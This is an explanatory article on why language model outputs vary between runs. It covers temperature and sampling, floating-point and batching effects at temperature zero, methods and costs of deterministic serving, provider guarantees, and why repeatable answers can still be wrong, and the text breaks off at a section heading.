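# Nondeterminism in language models, and how far tools and external checks make up for it

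## How a language model produces text, and what can vary

A language model is a computer program that takes a piece of text and assigns a probability to each possible next word. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, which their developers train on enormous collections of writing. To produce an answer, software picks a next word according to the probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model on the longer text, repeating these steps until the answer is complete. The pick usually involves chance, so the same question can get a different answer each time it is asked. Engineers call such a system nondeterministic.

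A language model's answers to the same question may differ from run to run, and any one of them may be wrong. These are separate problems, and fixing one may not fix the other. Most older software is more predictable and easier to check. A spreadsheet gives the same total each time it adds up the same column, and anyone who doubts the total can redo the sum.

### From text to probabilities

Models read and write in tokens. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. It averages about four characters, so 100 tokens are about 60 to 80 words, according to Google Cloud's documentation page *Content generation parameters*. Each model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, had 50,257, and some current models have more than 200,000, according to Pietsch's *Words as Difference Makers* (2026).

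For every token in the vocabulary the model computes a raw score, the logit. The computation has two stages, which Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, sets out. First the network condenses the whole text so far into one list of a few thousand numbers. It then multiplies this list, entry by entry, with a list of equal length that belongs to the candidate token, and adds up the products. The sum is the logit, and it can be any number, positive or negative. A formula known as softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

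*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*)

Here *z*ᵢ is the logit of token *i*, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and *T* is the temperature, a positive number that whoever runs the model can set. The exponential makes every score positive, and the division makes the results add up to one.

If a vocabulary has only three tokens, with logits 2, 1 and 0, their exponentials at temperature 1 are 7.39, 2.72 and 1. Dividing each by their sum, 11.11, gives probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. At temperature 0.5, dividing by *T* doubles the logits to 4, 2 and 0, and the first token's probability rises to 0.87. A temperature of 2 halves the logits and lowers the first token's probability.

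| Temperature | Token with logit 2 | Token with logit 1 | Token with logit 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.19 |

(Rounding makes two of the rows add up to 1.01.) The ranking is the same in every row because temperature only widens or narrows the gaps between tokens. It adds no information. *On Applications of Natural Language Processing and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) states that temperature "does not change what the model knows".

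After picking a token, the software appends it to the text and the model computes new logits. The loop stops when the software picks a special end token or the answer reaches a length limit. Since each pick becomes part of the input for the next, small early differences can grow. If an answer opens with "Yes" on one run and "No" on another, each run will tend to continue with reasons that fit its own opening. The basic loop never deletes a token, so a model can correct itself only by writing the correction afterwards.

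### Picking the next token

The simplest rule is greedy decoding, which always takes the token with the highest probability. It is also called temperature zero. The formula would divide by zero at *T* = 0, but the top token's probability approaches one as *T* approaches zero, and software treats a setting of zero as greedy decoding. In theory this involves no randomness, but the output of real services still varies somewhat at temperature zero because of how their hardware does arithmetic.

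Greedy decoding can miss the most probable text. Suppose token A has probability 0.6 and token B has 0.4, and the best continuation has probability 0.5 after A but 0.9 after B. Greedy decoding picks A and produces a two-token text with probability 0.30, while the best text starting with B has probability 0.36. *Beyond Tokens*, a survey of decoding methods by Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), therefore describes greedy choices as only locally optimal.

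The alternative is sampling, which picks the next token at random according to the probabilities. Aboulalaâ compares it to throwing a dart at a line. The line has length one and is divided into pieces, one for each token, whose lengths equal the tokens' probabilities. In the example above, the first two pieces end at 0.67 and 0.91. The dart's position is a random number between 0 and 1, so 0.35 selects the first token and 0.70 selects the second. The model determines only the lengths of the pieces, and the random number contains no information about language.

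If the top token has a probability of 0.67 at every step, the chance that sampling selects it ten times in a row, as greedy decoding would, is 0.67 to the tenth power, or about 2%. The top token's probability is often much higher, for instance after "The capital of France is", so a short factual answer may well come out the same each time, but a page of prose almost never will.

Plain sampling has a weakness too, because it can draw from the long tail of improbable tokens. Each is very unlikely, but there are tens of thousands of them. Aboulalaâ supposes that implausible tokens together hold 3% of the probability at each step. A text of 500 tokens then has about a one in four million chance of containing none. A single absurd token can derail the rest of the text, because the model continues from it. Lowering the temperature makes these tokens less likely but doesn't rule them out. Developers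 therefore exclude the tail before sampling, usually by one of two rules.

Top-k sampling keeps the *k* most probable tokens, rescales their probabilities to add up to one, and draws among them. With *k* = 2, the three-token example at temperature 1 becomes a choice between two tokens with probabilities 0.73 and 0.27. Fan and colleagues proposed the rule in 2018 for generating stories, and *Strategies for Structuring Story Generation* (2019) used it with *k* = 10 and a temperature of 0.8. Because *k* stays fixed while the model's certainty changes, ten candidates are far too many after "The capital of France is" and probably too few after "The story begins with".

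Top-p sampling, or nucleus sampling, varies how many tokens it keeps. It adds tokens in order, starting with the most probable, until their combined probability reaches a threshold *p*. In Google Cloud's example, tokens A, B and C have probabilities 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 and the threshold is 0.5, so the method keeps A and B and excludes C. These rules can be combined. For example, *MAGA-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for detecting machine-written text, reports using Google's Gemma 3 at temperature 1 with *k* = 64 and *p* = 0.95, and Meta's Llama 3.1 at temperature 0.6 with *p* = 0.9.

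Computers usually calculate the random numbers used in sampling with a formula that starts from a number called the seed, and the same seed always yields the same series. With a fixed seed, sampled text would be as repeatable as greedy text if the model also computed exactly the same probabilities each time. Services don't promise this repeatability. Google Cloud, for example, says it makes a "best effort" to return the same response for the same seed but doesn't guarantee it.

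### Why developers keep the randomness

The most obvious reason to use sampling is variety. Someone who asks for ten café names does not want the same name ten times. Developers also turned to sampling because greedy decoding produced poor text. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019), which introduced nucleus sampling, compared machine and human text for likelihood, diversity and repetition, and concluded that maximizing probability is the wrong aim for open-ended writing. Greedy text tended to fall into loops, because a phrase that has appeared once becomes more likely to appear again, and a rule that always takes the top token cannot break the loop. Human writing, by contrast, contains a fair number of mildly surprising words.

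That evidence comes from 2019 models and open-ended text, so it should not be applied to arithmetic or translation. Wang and colleagues note that greedy decoding is still widely used, including in Google's report on its first Gemini models. But the old fault still sometimes occurs. Google Cloud advises users whose model gets stuck in endless output to raise the temperature to at least 0.1.

Randomness also lets a model make several different attempts at a hard problem, and one may succeed where the greedy attempt fails. *Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) makes the broadest case for randomness. It argues that a single deterministic run hides how a model behaves, because rare but dangerous outputs show up only over many samples, and that forcing one answer per question rules out other lines of reasoning. The argument is convincing for testing a model and for searching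 among attempts, but less so when users need consistent answers, as when a bank's customer asks about a fee.

When a question has one right answer, whether sampling helps or hurts depends on whether the model ranks that answer first. If the model gives the right answer a probability of 0.67, greedy decoding finds it every time and sampling misses it about a third of the time. If the model gives a wrong answer that probability instead, greedy decoding is wrong every time, while sampling is sometimes right.

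Users of many current models can no longer make this choice. The restriction applies mainly to reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. Anthropic's *Migration guide* says that Claude Opus 4.7 and later Opus models reject any request with a non-default temperature, top-p or top-k. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells programmers to remove temperature and top-p unless they turn reasoning off, which they cannot do with GPT-6 Astra. Google's *What's new in Gemini 3.5 Flash* only advised against changing the settings. With Gemini 3.6 Flash, Google began to ignore them and announced that later generations would return an error. Users can usually set the reasoning effort instead, which controls how much working the model does but not the draw. For more consistent output, Google recommends putting explicit rules in the instructions, though these can only narrow the range of answers,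 not determine which one the model gives.

### Four properties that are easy to confuse

People often confuse four things when they discuss reliability. A procedure is random by design if its developers deliberately included a random draw. A system is repeatable if the same input and settings always produce an identical output. An output is correct if it is true or does what the task required. A guarantee of correctness is a reason, available before anyone relies on the output, why it cannot fail to meet a stated requirement.

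A chat service that samples at temperature 1 with a fresh seed for each request is random by design and not repeatable. If the operator fixed the seed, the service would still be random by design but would come close to being repeatable. Joshi and colleagues point out that people often want something looser than identical output, such as a stable spread of answers over many runs, or answers that keep the same meaning in different words. Both aims are reasonable, but "repeatable" is most useful in the strict sense because anyone can check it by comparing two outputs character by character.

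It is easy to make a program repeatable without making it correct. A program that prints "Sydney" whenever someone asks for the capital of Australia gives the same wrong answer every time. Greedy decoding also repeats its mistakes wherever a wrong token has the highest probability. It avoids the errors that come from sampling an unlikely token, but not the errors that the model itself ranks first. There is no reason to expect those to be rare, since training rewards a model for predicting the next token in its training text, whether or not the text was true. A high probability, in Aboulalaâ's phrase, means "typical, not correct", and a hallucination, a plausible but false statement, can be very typical. *A Dialectic Pipeline for Improving LLM Robustness* (2026) overlooks this when it warns that sampling raises the risk of incorrect output and describes this as a problem that greedy decoding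 does not have.

Suppose a model is asked for the capital of Australia a hundred times and answers "Canberra" every time. This doesn't guarantee that the next answer will be correct, because nothing in the procedure rules out "Sydney". The hundred correct answers are good evidence about how the model will answer this question in this wording, but weaker evidence about other questions or wordings.

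A method that uses chance can still guarantee its result. Randomised quicksort, a standard method for putting a list in order, chooses its dividing points at random, so its steps vary between runs, yet a mathematical proof shows that it always returns the sorted list. The guarantee covers only the sorting, so if someone typed a wrong number into the list, that number will still be wrong in the sorted list.

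### Tool calls and agents

A language model can do more if it leaves tasks such as sorting to ordinary software. It does this through a tool call, a structured request that the model writes and the software carries out, such as a search, a calculation or a change to a database. Suppose a user asks for 17.5% of 48,213, and the developer has given the model a description of a calculator. The model writes the calculator's name and the calculation, token by token like any other text. The developer's program recognises the request, runs the calculation and adds the result, 8,437.275, to the text, and the model continues from there. In OpenAI's guide, too, the developer's application runs such tools. An agent is a model that works in a loop, making a tool call, reading the result and choosing what to do next, sometimes over hundreds of steps.

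Vendors present the loop as a source of reliability. According to Google's *What's new in Gemini 3.8 Flash*, the model "calls tools iteratively, and verifies its work along the way". The general claim behind such descriptions is that software can make an unreliable generator dependable by looking things up, executing steps and checking the results. The claim is plausible because a tool such as a calculator does not sample or hallucinate. But the model generates its request to the calculator by the same process as the rest of its text. If it writes 48,231 where the user wrote 48,213, the calculator will compute correctly with the wrong number.

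## Why temperature zero does not give identical answers, and what repeatability costs

On a busy server, greedy decoding often gives different text for the same prompt, though in theory it should always give the same text. This happens because the order in which the hardware adds up numbers depends on how many other requests the server is handling. Since 2025 several groups have shown how to remove this variation, but most of their methods slow the server down.

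### From a rounding error to a different text

Computers store most fractional numbers in floating-point format, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and rounds away the rest. This makes a sum depend on the order of the additions. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 1000, 4, 4 and 4, whose exact sum is 1012. Adding from left to right, it first gets 1004, which it rounds to 1000. Rounding removes the next two 4s in the same way, so the total is 1000. If it adds the numbers in pairs instead, the first pair again gives 1000, but the second gives 8. The total is then 1008, which rounds to 1010.

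Real formats keep more digits than this, though sometimes only slightly more. Language models usually run in BF16, a 16-bit format precise to between two and three decimal digits. The next number it can hold after 1 is 1.0078125. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) add 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in this format. If the two small numbers come first, the result is 1.0078125. If the 1 comes second, both small numbers are rounded away and the result is exactly 1. In FP32, a 32-bit format, the two orders agree, but more precision only makes such discrepancies smaller. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 post for the AI company Thinking Machines, Horace He added the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders, using a format more precise than FP32, and got 102 different totals.

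Each logit is a sum of a few thousand products, and the earlier layers of the network compute many more such sums. Most of this work runs on graphics processors (GPUs), chips with many cores that calculate in parallel. For each operation, the software can choose among routines, called kernels, that divide a sum among the cores differently.

The fastest way to divide the additions among a chip's cores depends on how much work there is. To keep the cores busy, a server processes many requests together in a batch, and requests join or leave the batch between one token and the next. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the effect with a row of four numbers and a chip with two cores. When the batch holds one request, each core adds two of its numbers and the routine then combines the two results. When the batch holds four requests, there is enough work to give each core whole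 rows, which it adds from left to right. If the row is 1000, 4, 4 and 4 and the chip rounds each result to three significant digits, the same request gets 1010 on a quiet server and 1000 on a busy one. The contents of the other requests never enter the sum, so those requests affect it only through the size and shape of the batch.

In a real model the discrepancy is much smaller, and it usually doesn't affect greedy decoding because the top token leads by a wide margin. It can change the output when the top two tokens are nearly tied. Yuan and colleagues show two runs of one model on the same question that agree up to a certain word. One run then gives "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, while the other gives "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%, so greedy decoding picks a different word in each. After that, the model is continuing two different texts, which changes its logits much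 more than rounding does.

In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) measured how this spreads. They ran 350 requests through Meta's Llama 3.1 8B one at a time, then again on a server receiving six requests a second, and compared the 512-token outputs. Typically the first few hundred tokens were identical, and some outputs matched to the end. But after the first difference, most pairs rarely matched again.

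Because of the softmax formula, the same rounding error changes some tokens' probabilities more than others. Suppose there are only two candidate tokens and rounding shifts the gap between their logits by 0.1, a deliberately large amount. If that shift favors the first token, it raises a probability of 0.50 to about 0.525, but a probability of 0.99 only to about 0.991. *Beyond Reproducibility* (Fu, Martínez and colleagues, 2026) found this pattern by running questions 50 times each in batches with other questions, using four models on three Nvidia GPUs and one Huawei chip. The logits varied by similar amounts at all probability levels, but the probabilities varied noticeably only between about 0.2 and 0.8. For roughly 90% of the candidate tokens, the probability moved by less than 0.01% over all the runs, mostly because it was already close to zero. For about 1%, the movement reached 5%.

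Under greedy decoding, these shifts change the output only when they change which token ranks highest. Under sampling, they can change it even when the top token stays the same, so a fixed seed alone does not make sampled text repeatable. In the picture of the dart thrown at a line, the seed sends the dart to exactly the same spot, but the boundaries between the pieces move slightly, and a dart that lands near a boundary can select a different token.

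### Why random thread order is mostly not the cause

A popular explanation is that the variation comes from the GPU itself. A GPU runs thousands of threads, or strands of calculation, at once. If each thread adds its result to a shared total as soon as it finishes, the order of the additions will change from run to run. Yuan and colleagues give this explanation, writing that thread scheduling determines the order, and Fu and colleagues give a similar one.

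Atomic adds can make results vary between runs, because the hardware ensures that every contribution counts but doesn't fix the order in which they are added. However, Thinking Machines points out that generating text with a language model typically involves no atomic adds. Each core can add up a whole row when there are many rows, and when there are few, a routine can split each sum into parts. For example, it can divide 100 numbers into five groups of 20, add the groups in parallel, and combine the five results in a fixed order. This adds very little time, so developers had little reason to accept a random order in the standard routines.

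Two simple tests support this. He multiplied the same pair of large matrices on a GPU 1,000 times and got bit-for-bit identical results. He then multiplied only the first row of a matrix instead of all 2,048 rows, and the values for that row differed, although repeating this calculation also gives the same result each time. So the results are repeatable for a given batch but change with its size.

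A server that received exactly the same requests at the same moments would therefore return the same texts. The texts vary because the traffic varies, and no single user can see or control the traffic. Forcing the threads to finish in order would not help with text generation, since the order is already fixed for each batch size, though thread order does matter for some other operations, including a common way of computing one step of training. Switching to another kind of chip would not help either, because servers that run on ordinary processors or Google's TPUs also batch their requests.

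### How much the output changes

Thinking Machines sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model from Alibaba, 1,000 times at temperature zero and had it write 1,000 tokens each time. This produced 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All of them were identical for the first 102 tokens. At token 103, where the text gives Feynman's birthplace, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". Both are true, since Queens is part of the city. Sampling at temperature 1 would almost certainly have produced 1,000 different texts of that length. Rounding causes much less variety than that, but still enough to fail any check that requires identical output.

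Yuan and colleagues tested whether it also changes the quality of the answers, using models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They ran each model with greedy decoding in 12 settings, covering every combination of two GPU types, two or four GPUs, and batch sizes of 8, 16 or 32. The table gives the standard deviation of accuracy across the 12 settings, in percentage points. AIME 2024 is a set of 30 problems from an American mathematics competition, MATH500 has 500 problems, and FP16 is a 16-bit format somewhat more precise than BF16.

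| Model | AIME, BF16 | AIME, FP16 | AIME, FP32 | MATH500, BF16 | MATH500, FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | 9.15 | 5.74 | 0 | 1.04 | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B (reasoning) | 4.60 | 6.00 | 0 | 1.59 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 0 | 0.83 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 1.30 | 0 | 0.94 | 0.13 |

The paper's abstract describes the first figure as "up to 9% variation in accuracy", which understates it. A standard deviation of 9.15 points across 12 settings means that the best and worst settings differed by at least six problems out of 30. Reasoning models are affected more because they write thousands of tokens before answering, often with near-ties along the way. The first model's answers to AIME problems also varied in length, with a standard deviation of about 9,000 tokens. On MATH500, more than 90% of its answers diverged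 at some point in BF16, but only 2.2% did in FP32.

These results are more relevant to comparing scores between laboratories than to a single service, because the type and number of GPUs changed along with the batch size. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) varied only the number of simultaneous requests. They gave two models the 1,319 test problems of GSM8K, a collection of school-level word problems, on the same hardware and software, first 8 at a time, then 64, then all at once. With SGLang, a widely used open-source program for serving models, the text of the solution changed on 790 problems for Qwen3-30B and 484 for Llama 3.1 70B. The final answer changed on 33 and 16 problems, respectively.

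Qwen3-30B's accuracy barely changed across the three loads, ranging from 93.71% to 94.01%. That is a difference of four problems, so most of the 33 changes must have cancelled out or replaced one wrong answer with another. Scores on AIME varied much more because the test is smaller, its problems are harder and the answers are longer. A stable average is reassuring for someone who publishes benchmark scores on a large test, but a person who asks one of those 33 questions may still get a different answer when the load changes.

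Zhao and colleagues cite a much larger gap, up to 70%, that Atil and colleagues found in repeated runs of commercially hosted models. That figure compares the best and worst outcomes available across all the runs, so it is closer to an upper limit than to the difference you would see between two runs.

Fu and colleagues saw more variation with larger batches, while Yuan and colleagues saw less. They may have measured different things, since Fu's group used a single GPU and changed the other requests in the batch, while Yuan's group kept the batch size fixed and changed the number of GPUs. The case for higher precision is weaker under sampling than under greedy decoding. When Yuan and colleagues sampled 64 answers to each AIME problem, the averages varied by less than one percentage point between settings in every format, and for one model they varied more in FP32 than in BF16. With only 30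 problems, sampling noise could account for much of this.

### Ways to make the output repeatable

The simplest remedy is to process every request alone, but this leaves most of the hardware's capacity unused. Calculating in FP32 is another option, but it takes about twice the memory and time of BF16. Yuan and colleagues' LayerCast stores the model in BF16 and converts each piece to FP32 just before using it. It needs 34% less memory than full FP32, and fewer than 3.4% of answers diverged. But higher precision only makes flips rarer, while the other remedies are meant to rule them out for a given setup.

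#### Batch-invariant routines

A routine is batch-invariant if its result for one request does not depend on the other requests in the batch. In Zhao's example of the four numbers, such a routine would always add them in pairs, even when the batch is large and the extra step gains nothing. For attention, the part of the network that relates each token to the earlier ones, the work grows with the length of the text and has to be split up. Standard software sets the number of pieces and divides the text evenly, so 1,000 tokens might become four pieces of 250. Thinking Machines instead fixed the size of the pieces, giving three of 256 tokens and one of 232, so the boundaries no longer move when the load changes.

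With these routines, all 1,000 Feynman texts were identical, but the routines are slower. In a test with a smaller Qwen model, vLLM, another popular serving program, took 26 seconds to write 1,000 short texts. With the new routines it took 55 seconds, or 42 after some improvement. Both vLLM and SGLang have since added modes of this kind. vLLM's documentation page *Batch Invariance* still labels the feature as beta and warns that it may reduce performance.

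These modes apply to the whole server, so they slow down every request. Gond and colleagues ran 11 requests together on SGLang and got 931 tokens per second. When one of the 11 needed repeatable output, the whole batch had to use the slower routines and the speed fell to 415.

#### Generate fast, then verify

LLM-42, a system that Gond and colleagues built at Microsoft Research and the University of Washington, adds overhead only to requests that ask for repeatability. It relies on flips being rare and on most fast routines adding numbers in the same order whenever the batch has the same shape. The server first generates a few dozen tokens the fast way, in whatever batch is running. It then recomputes them in a single pass of fixed size, so that the additions always happen in the same order. If the two versions match, the server sends the tokens to the user. Otherwise, it keeps the tokens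 before the first mismatch, replaces the mismatched token with the recomputed one, discards the rest and continues from there.

Each verification pass yields at least one final token, so the process cannot get stuck. The pass also overwrites the intermediate results that the fast pass left in memory, because their small rounding differences could flip a later token. More than half of the requests needed no correction. When every request had to be repeatable, the server recomputed at most 11% of the tokens in any test. In the test with 11 requests, LLM-42 reached 911 tokens per second. Here, "verify" means confirming that the server would produce the same text every time, not that the text is true.

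CoRun, from Zhao and colleagues at Nanjing University, Tencent and Peking University, uses the second observation differently. It processes each prompt alone, then generates in batches that always have 256 places, filling the empty ones with dummy tokens. This works well for large jobs that keep most places occupied. It is wasteful for a single user, and with more than 64 places it was slower than batch-invariant routines.

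#### Fix only what depends on the batch

Detent starts from the finding that many fast routines are already batch-invariant once their settings are fixed. But the serving program uses the batch to select a routine and its settings, such as how many pieces to split attention into. Xin and colleagues wrote the selection rules as a small program and used a solver to find the fewest values they must hold constant to keep the batch from affecting the selection. The solver found that six values were needed for Llama 3.1 70B and nine for Qwen3-30B. A second program then tries permitted values and keeps the fastest for the expected kind of traffic.

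With these values fixed, Detent was only slightly slower than the ordinary software, but the best values depend on the traffic. On Qwen3-30B, long documents took up to 4.17 times as much time to process with values tuned for short chats as with values tuned for those documents. An operator can tune again, but new values may change the order of the additions, so the outputs may no longer match the old ones.

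#### What the slowdowns add up to

In the table, throughput is the total number of tokens per second and latency is the time a user waits.

| Method | Measured result | Compared with | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| First batch-invariant routines | 1.6 times the running time | vLLM's default | Thinking Machines |
| SGLang's deterministic mode | 24–36% less throughput | SGLang's default | Gond and colleagues |
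| vLLM's batch-invariant mode | Up to 74% less throughput | vLLM's default | Zhao and colleagues |
| Both of these modes | 1.67–10.3 times the latency per token | Each program's default | Xin and colleagues |
| LLM-42, with 2% of requests repeatable | 1.03 times the median latency | SGLang's default | Gond and colleagues |
| CoRun | 15–324% more throughput | vLLM's batch-invariant mode | Zhao and colleagues |
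| Detent | 1.04–1.17 times the latency per token | Each program's default | Xin and colleagues |

The rows come from different models, machines and workloads, and most groups were testing their own method, so small differences mean little. The figure of 10.3 is inflated because requests in that test arrived faster than the slow mode could answer them and queued up. When Xin and colleagues reduced the load to what each mode could handle, two of the bad cases still took 2.0 to 2.3 times as long as Detent.

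Xin and colleagues ran the best direct comparison, using Llama 3.1 8B on a single GPU. Detent's median latency was 3.5% to 5.1% above that of ordinary SGLang, and SGLang's deterministic mode was 39% to 49% above it. LLM-42 took 15% to 20% longer than Detent even when only 2% of its requests had to be repeatable, and about four to five times as long when all of them did. For large offline jobs on long documents, LLM-42 was slightly ahead of Detent as long as no more than a fifth of the requests had to be repeatable. Xin and colleagues had to adapt LLM-42 to a newer version of SGLang for the comparison, but the adapted version's throughput was within about 1% of the original's. If these results hold up elsewhere, repeatability for every user now adds a few percent to the running time on well-tuned hardware, whereas a year earlier it could easily double it.

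### What a server has to hold constant

Batch size is not the only thing that varies inside a server. The server may process a long prompt all at once or in chunks. It may also store the intermediate results for a prompt's opening and reuse them when another request begins the same way, or delete them to save memory and compute them again. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) therefore calls a whole serving system deterministic only if two requests with the same prompt and the same starting state of the random number generator always get bit-for-bit identical logits at every position that both outputs reach. This must hold however the server handles batching, chunking and the reuse of stored results, as long as the model's weights, the number formats, and all hardware and software that affect the values stay the same.

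The existing modes often failed this test. On Llama 3.1 8B, vLLM's batch-invariant mode passed every comparison. SGLang's deterministic mode passed with one attention routine, but with another it matched in only 3 of 384 comparisons between generating a text token by token and reading the same text as a prompt. On Google's Gemma 3 4B, both modes produced mismatches in every category. Qin and colleagues do not call these results bugs, and vLLM's list of validated models includes Llama 3.1 but not Gemma 3. A mismatch in the logits may also leave every token unchanged. Still, an operator cannot assume that a deterministic mode covers every model and every way the server might process a request.

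Qin and colleagues also built a server, Vosti, that meets the definition. It fixes its routines in advance and reuses stored results only when the text matches exactly. A computer-checked proof covers the scheduling and the memory, and an automatic analysis covers the routines, on the assumption that the compiler and the GPU work as intended. Vosti's outputs matched in all 5,488 comparisons over seven models. It generated tokens 1.36 to 3.19 times as fast as vLLM's batch-invariant mode, but more slowly than SGLang's deterministic mode and the default modes of vLLM and SGLang. The definition deliberately leaves out correctness, and Qin and colleagues note that a server that always returned zeros would satisfy it.

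### What commercial services promise

None of the large providers guarantees identical output. According to OpenAI's *Advanced usage* guide, programmers can get "(mostly) deterministic" outputs by setting a seed and keeping everything else the same. Each response includes a system fingerprint, a code that identifies the current configuration of OpenAI's servers. OpenAI says this configuration may change a few times a year, and that there is a small chance of a different response even when the seed, settings and fingerprint all match. Microsoft, which sells access to OpenAI's models, calls some variation in that situation "not uncommon". Anthropic states that results are not fully deterministic even at temperature 0.0, and Google Cloud promises only the "best effort" already mentioned.

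Providers are also removing the controls. A user on OpenAI's developer forum reports, in the thread *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?*, that OpenAI has marked the seed as deprecated in its older interface, Chat Completions, and that the newer one, Responses, has no seed. Recent Claude Opus models reject any temperature other than the default. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many providers, says that the setting "will be ignored" for Claude Opus 4.7, so someone who sets temperature zero there gets ordinary sampling and no error message.

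Anyone who needs exact repetition today therefore has to run an open-weight model on their own or rented hardware, in one of the modes above, and keep the software version fixed. Everyone else can store the outputs instead, to keep a record of what the model wrote even if nobody can reproduce it.

### What repeatability is good for

The most obvious use of repeatability is debugging, because a programmer who cannot reproduce a fault cannot easily tell whether a change has fixed it. Some faults in serving software appear only in certain batches, and with ordinary routines they are hard to distinguish from harmless rounding differences. Repeatability also helps with automated tests, which can check for identical output and treat any difference as a sign that something has changed.

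A second use of repeatability is auditing by re-execution. If the server is repeatable, anyone with the same model, hardware and settings can rerun a request and compare the results bit for bit. A customer or regulator could then check that a provider used the model it charged for, not a cheaper one. With ordinary routines, an honest provider could fail this comparison, so an auditor has to allow some difference, which makes cheating harder to detect. The method also requires access to the model's weights, which the companies behind the leading closed models do not release.

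Repeatability can also stabilise reinforcement learning, a training method in which a model writes many answers, a program scores them, and training makes the tokens in high-scoring answers more probable. This requires the probability each token had when the model wrote it. Usually one program generates the answers and another recomputes the probabilities, and the two round differently, so the model is in effect trained on answers from a slightly different model. Xin and colleagues found that only 1.0% to 47.7% of the tokens had exactly matching probabilities, depending on the training step.

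This mismatch can make training collapse. In a training run by Xin and colleagues with ordinary software, the average reward fell from 0.733 at step 299 to 0.436 at step 500, and the model's score on AIME 2024 dropped from 29.2% to 8.5%. With Detent generating the answers and the same routines in the trainer, the probabilities matched exactly and the reward rose to 0.843, but each token took 18% longer. This was a hard case, because Xin and colleagues chose a training recipe already known to collapse in BF16. Thinking Machines saw a similar collapse and found that a standard statistical correction for the mismatch also prevented it. Exact repeatability is therefore one of several remedies, though it removes the mismatch, while the correction only compensates for it.

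### The case against a single fixed output

Joshi and colleagues argue against making models deterministic at all, because a single deterministic run hides how a model behaves. They report that models which looked perfectly reliable on a standard prompt, with one greedy answer each, failed substantially more often when the wording changed. Some abilities that appeared in larger models under repeated sampling did not show up in greedy output. They also warn that if a model always responds in the same way, an attacker who finds a prompt that gets past its safeguards can reuse it and be certain it will work.

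Much of this argues against greedy decoding or testing a model only once, and repeatable arithmetic requires neither. The example in vLLM's documentation runs the batch-invariant mode at temperature 0.7 with the seed 42. A tester can collect a thousand different answers from a thousand seeds and later reproduce any of them from its seed. This helps with rare dangerous outputs, because a tester who finds one can reproduce it and study it. Seeds can also address the security concern. A service can draw a new seed for each request and record it privately, so an attacker faces the usual randomness while the operator can still replay what happened.

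The variation that batch-invariant routines remove is also a poor measure of the range of answers the model might give. In the Feynman experiment, 8 of 1,000 texts contained "New York City", but this does not mean that the model gave those words a probability of 0.8%. The split depended on how close the two candidates were and on which batches the requests landed in. With different traffic, it might have been 500 to 500, or there might have been no split at all. Joshi and colleagues themselves separate deliberate sampling from numerical noise. They want variation to reflect the model's real uncertainty and not uncontrolled rounding, and batch-invariant arithmetic serves that aim.

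Their objection does hold against the common habit of running a test once at temperature zero and treating the result as a fact about the model. Making that run perfectly repeatable would only make the habit look more rigorous. None of these methods affects their finding about reworded prompts, because a reworded prompt is a different input, and a server can be deterministic however much its answers to different inputs vary.

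## Why a repeatable answer can still be wrong

Making a server repeatable does not help when the model ranks a wrong answer first. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. Three attempts produced 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. They also asked how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, and the model answered 2 or 3 in all ten trials, though the correct answer is 1. Removing the randomness would have made these answers consistent, but almost certainly still wrong.

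### Why imitating true text still produces errors

Developers train a model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to imitate a huge collection of text, and the result is called a base model. In post-training, developers adjust the base model to follow instructions and give useful answers. Kalai and colleagues at OpenAI and Georgia Tech proved that pretraining leads to errors even if every sentence in the training text is true.

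The proof compares writing statements with an easier task, judging whether a statement is valid. It divides all the plausible statements on a subject into a set *V* of valid ones and a set *E* of errors. In the judging task, half of the statements are valid ones, drawn in proportion to how often they occur in the training text, and half are errors drawn at random. Any language model can be used for this task by accepting a statement if the model gives it a probability of more than 1/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of errors in *E*.

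This rule can make two kinds of mistake, and both imply errors in the model's output. Suppose it accepts 30% of the errors. Each accepted error has a probability above 1/|*E*|, so the model produces one of them more than 30% of the time. Suppose the rule also rejects valid statements that make up 20% of the training text. If rejected statements are as common in the model's output as in the training text, they make up 20% of its output too. Nearly all of these are errors, because there are few valid statements and each rejected one has a probability of at most 1/|*E*|. In total, the model produces errors about 50% of the time, twice the 25% of exam statements that the rule misjudges.

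The general result is:

error rate ≥ 2 × misjudgement rate − |*V*|/|*E*| − *δ*

The term |*V*|/|*E*| is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right. A birthday question has two valid replies, the right date and "I don't know", and 364 wrong dates, so the term is about 0.5%. The term *δ* is the gap between the share of the model's output that lies above the threshold and the corresponding share of the training text. It measures calibration, or how well a model's probabilities match actual frequencies. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 30% of the days when they forecast a 30% chance of rain.

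Pretraining tends to make *δ* small. If the model gave too much or too little probability to statements above the threshold, multiplying those probabilities by a constant would improve its predictions of the training text, which is what pretraining optimizes. Consistent with this, OpenAI found that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning.

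### Birthdays that appear once

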